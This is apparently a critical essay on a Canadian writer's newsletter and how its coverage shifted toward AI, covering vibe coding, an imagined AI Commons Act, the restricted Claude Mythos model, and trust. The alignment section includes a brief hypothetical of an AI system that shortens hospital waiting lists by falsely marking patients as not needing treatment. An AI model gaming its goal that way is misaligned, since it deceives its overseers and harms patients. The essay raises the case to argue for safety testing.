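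In no. 263, Hirsh asks readers to like, comment and share, because those signals are how the work circulates. He also warns that e-mailed replies don't reliably reach him, whereas the Gazette had invited readers to reply to the e-mail. The request for likes is slightly awkward, since he had published an issue called "The Future Will Not Be Measured" six months earlier, but a free newsletter on a large platform has few other ways to be found.

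A small readership could still be enough for Hirsh, because Metaviews also does intelligence briefing and public programming for organisations, and he gives speeches. A few hundred readers might be worth more to him than ten thousand if they include a conference organiser, though he doesn't say the newsletter brings in work.

The comments are friendly. Under no. 263, one reader jokes about the picture of puppies, and another, who had found the newsletter that day, praises a piece on hybrid war in the prairies and offers a theory about Darwin. The comments under no. 288 include a compliment in cricketing terms and a good question about what would go wrong first in the system Hirsh describes. None of these comments disputes anything he wrote, which is a little surprising because he tells readers they needn't agree.

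The disagreement may be happening on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The Gazette had a Signal group by December 2023, for sharing links and reminders about salons. By no. 263 the group was a place to argue in good faith, trade sources and test ideas "before they harden into positions", and readers had to apply by e-mail to join. Some of the link-sharing that once filled the Gazette may have moved there too. Because the group is private, outsiders can't see how many members it has or whether they ever change Hirsh's mind.

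## How the coverage moved toward artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

Artificial intelligence was one of Hirsh's subjects well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the January 2021 issue on open source intelligence, he describes Metaviews as a research journey "regarding artificial intelligence, democracy, and participatory media", and says this journey had led him to argue that data is not neutral. That argument applies to AI because most AI systems learn from records of what people have done. If a company's managers have favoured applicants from two or three universities, a program that learns from their decisions will probably give such applicants higher scores, and those scores will look more impartial than the managers' decisions did.

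The rest of that issue has little about AI, and the October 2019 extract is about platforms and the people who use them. Hirsh's 2016 essay on Uber contains more about algorithms than either. He concluded there that people who build an automated system remain responsible for what it does, and that conclusion is a good guide to his later writing on AI.

### The Gazette in 2024

The Eco Punks Gazette published Issues 22 to 41 between January and August 2024 and filed twelve of the twenty under AI. Only one of the twelve, a winter report on AI by Hirsh and Herrle, has no other tag. The rest mixed AI with health, politics or television. The subtitle of Issue 23 refers to Alan Bates, who led the British sub-postmasters blamed by the Post Office for losses that existed only in its faulty accounting software. The software wasn't AI, but the Post Office had believed it over hundreds of its own people,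 which is close to what interests Hirsh about AI.

Three of these issues came out within a week that February. The winter report's subtitle called for "participatory cybersecurity", and Issue 29 covered Latimer, a language model designed to represent Black history and culture better than competing models do. Issue 30 was "The Slow Down Issue", subtitled "Gumming up the Gears of Effective Accelerationism". Effective accelerationists want AI and other technologies to develop as fast as possible. Some of their opponents fear that companies will build systems nobody can control, and others think that workers and voters need time to object. Hirsh's later essays mostly fit the second view.

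Two items from that October show how he wrote about AI just as he restarted Metaviews. In *Librarians vs Libertarians*, Issue 45 of the Eco Punks Gazette, he suggests that people's relationship with algorithms has more to do with language than with data. He reasons that every search result and recommendation is a piece of language that shapes what people think, and that this helps explain why conspiracy theories spread so well. He compares the relationship to keeping a pet, where the food (the data) matters but the relationship depends on how owner and animal communicate.

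This is a useful correction to the habit of discussing platforms only in terms of privacy. It is weaker as an account of how the algorithms work, because a recommendation system can learn a great deal from how long people watch something, without using any language. According to the same issue, two videos of one of the farm's dogs had each reached millions of views on TikTok.

In the other item, Hirsh worries that people will hand their decisions to algorithms. He thinks being human now includes knowing when to ignore a protocol, but he doesn't say how anyone would know. A nurse who overrides a dosage warning may have noticed something about the patient that the software missed, or may just be tired, and hospitals have protocols partly because the two feel the same to the nurse. Hirsh also doesn't discuss who writes the protocol, which later became his usual question.

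### An imaginary minister

Metaviews (2025) published no. 178 on 14 May, the day after news broke that Prime Minister Mark Carney's government had a new minister of AI. In it, Hirsh pretends to have received a speech from a parallel dimension, where a better minister introduces an "AI Commons Act". The minister argues that private companies are competent only at serving themselves and can see AI only as a means of profit and control. The minister adds that the market failed to solve climate change and inequality, so there is no reason to trust it with intelligence.

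The draft law is detailed for a joke. It would turn large language models, data repositories and national computing facilities that serve public purposes into public infrastructure under a new Crown agency. Citizens' assemblies would meet every year and could give the agency binding orders. Communities would get their own AI laboratories, and researchers facing persecution for exposing harmful practices could live in Canada. The law would ban AI surveillance, predictive policing and emotion recognition, and tax the profits of automation to pay for retraining and social programmes. Bednar had proposed government-built platforms on the podcast in 2021, and the draft extends that idea to AI.

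Hirsh gives no costs, although the minister promises to "outbuild" some of the richest companies in the world. The agency would also have a conflict of interest, because it would run public AI services while deciding whether to license every private AI system in Canada, including its competitors. The licensing requirement is also too broad. On a plain reading of the act, it would have covered the Bakunin Bot, an open source farm robot that Metaviews was building and that Hirsh was writing about a month later.

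### Prompts and power

The robot prompted Metaviews' *The Soft Coup of Vibe Coding* (2025), no. 204. Vibe coding means describing in ordinary language what a program should do and letting an AI system write the code. Hirsh warns at the start that many readers may find the issue unintelligible. He claims that authority is passing from people who can write code to people who know what to ask for. He calls prompts "the new policies" and interfaces the new legislatures.

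There is some truth in this, since a farmer who wants a program to open a gate when the water trough runs low no longer has to hire a programmer or wait for a manufacturer to offer one. Hirsh's own examples are more political. They include a mutual aid network whose logistics system learns only from radical literature and disaster manuals, and a prison abolition group with a chatbot that answers questions about justice. He introduces them as "real and imagined" without saying which are which, so they aren't evidence that activists were already working this way.

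He also raises the best objection to his own argument. The model that interprets a prompt is often invisible and proprietary, he writes, and the infrastructure beneath it remains centralised. The company that trains the model therefore still decides which requests succeed, and can change that decision overnight. The farmer now has a program to control the gate, but depends on the company's model and may be unable to tell whether the code is safe. The farmer has real power over the gate, but much less than Hirsh suggests when he says that people who write prompts are becoming "the people writing reality".

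Two weeks later Hirsh published no. 212, "Can AI Kill Copyright?", subtitled "And what can we do to help?" Wanting to abolish copyright is consistent with his long support for open source and the commons. It is harder to reconcile with no. 197, "The Artist vs The Algorithm", from the previous month, since copyright is one of the few legal tools artists have against AI companies. Without copyright, a small collective could reuse a film studio's work, but the studio or an AI company could also reuse the collective's.

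In January 2026 Hirsh applied the idea of the commons to cars in *The Future of the Canadian Auto Industry is in the Commons*, Metaviews no. 269. Canada had put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric vehicles in 2024, and China had responded with tariffs that hurt Canadian canola and pork. Hirsh thinks simply lifting the tariff would be surrender, and suggests that Canada lift it while creating a commons for autonomous vehicles, with government purchases and a requirement to assemble cars in Canada. Cheap imports would help buyers, and Canada would build up its own industry in the software layer.

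"The Algorithm Is the Road", no. 270 (Metaviews, 2026), continued the argument. Hirsh describes autonomy as a layer of coordination that governs vehicles, infrastructure, software updates and diagnostics, and he wants it to be "participatory by design". The call for participation is one of his better ideas about AI, because a town that lets a company's self-driving cars onto its streets also accepts that company's rules about where they stop and who gives way.

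His comparison with the Avro Arrow, an advanced Canadian fighter jet that the government cancelled in 1959, is less convincing. Hirsh blames the cancellation on a national reflex to defend what already exists when Washington applies pressure. But the government scrapped the Arrow as its costs rose and missiles seemed to be making such aircraft less useful, so the decision is a poor example of that reflex. Canada had also already built and flown the Arrow, whereas the plan in no. 269 would start partly from Chinese cars.

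### Mythos and the "new regime"

By spring 2026, Hirsh was using AI to explain other events. All four issues that Metaviews filed under Hacking between January and April 2026 concern AI or automated driving. Judging by their titles, only two or three of the eight Hacking issues from 2025 do.

The most ambitious of the four is *Hormuz Closes, Mythos Opens*, no. 297, of 8 April. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Hirsh calls Glasswing a council and sees the release of Mythos as the formal beginning of a new regime. Under this regime, he argues, authority comes from the ability to see into the code that runs the world and intervene in it, and no longer from control of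 territory or resources.

He points out that Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation had joined the same programme, though some are fierce rivals, and infers that none of them could see enough alone. Mythos can read a whole codebase and find chains of weaknesses where human auditors find single bugs. Because it is expensive, a few institutions will use systems that they constantly scan and repair while everyone else keeps using devices with old flaws, making security, in his words, "a feature of class".

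A reader named Judy wrote that she hadn't understood this, and the next day Hirsh tried again in a better essay, Metaviews' *Understanding What's Happening* (2026), no. 298. He explains that an AI system that is good at writing software is also good at breaking it, and he expects OpenAI to match Mythos within weeks and Chinese companies to do so within a month or two. He also asks what will happen to intelligence agencies, which have long relied on secret software flaws for spying, once models can find those flaws and owners can fix them. He is less convincing when he tells readers to assume that other, undisclosed councils like Glasswing exist.

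Neither essay distinguishes between finding flaws and exploiting them, or gives figures for either. Finding a flaw might mean noticing that a program accepts a longer file name than it has room for, and exploiting it would mean constructing a file name that takes over the computer. A model could improve much more at one than at the other. The chains of weaknesses in no. 297 are closer to exploitation, but the new regime Hirsh describes governs through "control of insight", by knowing in advance where a system will break, which mostly requires finding flaws.

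Hirsh also overstates the divide between insiders who get patches and outsiders who remain exposed. When Apple fixes a flaw, anyone with a supported phone can get the update, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. He is right that many people put off updates, but the updates are free, so this is a different problem from being unable to afford them.

The essay's argument about price is its weakest part. Hirsh writes that capital controls entry, but Anthropic chose the participants, and one he names, the Linux Foundation, is a non-profit. He treats the high cost as a fact, but in no. 298 he admits that Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed the price, and he explains the expected high price as a way to keep malicious users out. If so, a company was deciding who could do what, which fits Hirsh's broader point about authority better than his point about money. The new regime also still depends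 on resources, since he describes its temples as built from "compute", which in practice means chips, electricity and land.

No. 302, "Howl at AI", followed on 23 April with the subtitle "The Acceleration of Complexity". The title probably refers to Allen Ginsberg's poem, and the subtitle suggests that the whiplash Hirsh had described in no. 298 had continued.

### Trust, and selling it

*Trust Cannot Be Automated*, no. 309 of Metaviews, examines Canada's national AI strategy, "AI for All", which makes trust its guiding aim. Hirsh defines trust as "the willingness to accept vulnerability" and asks what vulnerability Canadians are being told to accept, to whom they would be vulnerable, and what power they have to refuse. He argues that a government can train people to use a system whose terms it has already set and then call the result empowerment. He also says that Canada needs a public approach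 to AI and that this strategy isn't uniquely flawed.

An office clerk who gets a week's training on a new AI system may become quicker with it and still have no say in whether it grades her work. The definition lets Hirsh describe that situation precisely, while a survey of public confidence in AI would probably miss it.

He ends by directing readers to Metaviews' own trust service. On its home page in June 2026, Metaviews offered organisations briefings, workshops and plans for adopting AI, aimed at teams that don't yet understand the technology well enough to support it. Metaviews assumes these teams will end up supporting AI, which is close to the complaint in no. 309 that people are invited to participate after the decision. The company also sells briefings on AI governance and builds AI research tools for clients, according to its *Hire Us* page. This doesn't make the essay wrong, and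 a consultant who has watched a few adoptions go badly may know more than a critic who hasn't. But when Hirsh tells readers how much is at stake, they should know that he now earns money from organisations worried about AI.

AI also dominated some of the company's news monitoring. All eight items in the 2 June edition of *Pressure Systems*, Metaviews' *Dismantled Rules, Corporate IPOs, and Exported Biometrics* (2026), concern AI or facial recognition. Topics include Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the weak evidence for the claim that AI will help the climate. The opening paragraph presents the items as part of a shift from public regulation to "algorithmic enclosure".

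That paragraph overstates its material. It refers to the export of biometric surveillance across Africa and South Asia, but the item on exported surveillance is about Africa, and the Indian item is about a supercomputer deal. The summary presents that deal as a model for governments that want to own their AI hardware, which was one of the things Hirsh's imaginary minister wanted. Nine days later, the lead item was about anti-immigrant violence in Belfast and the role of Elon Musk's posts and his company's AI model, Grok, in it, so the monitoring wasn't only about AI.

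### AI inside Metaviews

Hirsh had also begun to build with AI. In Metaviews' *The Ecology of Intelligence*, no. 288, he describes several weeks of experiments that began as websites and turned into agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence. He imagines each member of the community having a personal agent that remembers their preferences and permissions and deals with specialised agents for them. Some of these specialised agents would gather news, others would interpret or debate it, and others would write reports and speeches. He warns that without governance, automation advances faster than accountability and errors spread faster than anyone can correct them.

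Hirsh's answer to "Who governs intelligence?" is that Metaviews would govern this system as its steward. It would remain accountable to the community, though he doesn't say how members could overrule it. In 2002 he and Stalder had thought that members' freedom to copy a project and leave kept its leaders honest, but no. 288 includes no equivalent. By June the website was using the name "The Salon" for an experiment with a panel of agents, whereas the salons of 2023 were meetings between readers.

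It is harder to tell whether AI writes the newsletter. Hirsh introduces the second explanation of Mythos with "We'll employ an LLM model with rougher edges for this issue". Taken literally, this means that a large language model wrote or helped write no. 298, and it hints that Hirsh used a smoother one for other issues. But he may be joking about writing the issue himself. The text that follows has "posses" for "possess" and a doubled "at", mistakes that people make much more often than language models do.

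### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Much research on AI safety is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A related worry is catastrophic risk, the risk of very large disasters, whether people cause them with AI or lose control of it. Hirsh does not discuss alignment in this sense in nos. 178, 204, 288, 297, 298 or 309. His imaginary minister comes close to dismissing the subject by saying that "the real risk is not AI itself" but leaving AI to people who treat it as an oil well.

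Hirsh comes closest to the other view in no. 298, where he says the wealthy are deploying systems "that they themselves do not understand" and doubts whether control is possible at all. He even sees some logic in US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's hostility toward Anthropic, since a state would naturally see such power in private hands as a threat. A safety researcher might then ask how anyone could test what these systems will do. Hirsh instead recommends "agentic literacy" for leaders, an understanding of what agents can do, are doing and should do, and ends with a call to imagine revolutionary systems.

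There is a good case for his emphasis. An AI system that does exactly what its owner intends can still be terrible for everyone else. Police whose facial recognition works perfectly have more power over a crowd than police whose cameras keep failing, and aligning the system more closely with their wishes would add to that power. Someone also has to decide which goals count as the intended ones. Even a purely technical safety test needs an institution that can demand the results and stop a release, so someone must hold that authority whichever danger seems worse.

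But public ownership doesn't make a system do what the public wants. Suppose one of the citizens' assemblies in no. 178 ordered the national AI agency to shorten hospital waiting lists, and the system learned to do it by marking patients as no longer needing treatment. It would have failed the public even though the right people held authority and chose a reasonable goal. Transparency rules might help someone notice, but the act's licences, which cover human rights, labour, the environment and accountability, don't require anyone to test whether a system is doing the job or faking the result. No. 288 has a similar gap. Hirsh says the agents act within boundaries set by human governance, but he doesn't explain what would keep them there.

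Open access is a harder problem for him, because two of his essays conflict over it. In no. 178 he wants countries and communities to share AI infrastructure around the world, and in no. 297 he objects that Mythos is exclusive. Yet he also accepts that Mythos can expose old flaws in almost any system. If Anthropic had given it to everyone in April, a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software could have used it to check the code, but so could anyone who wanted to attack the hospitals that run that software. The volunteer would then have needed weeks to write and distribute a fix, and any hospital that hadn't installed it would have remained open to attack.
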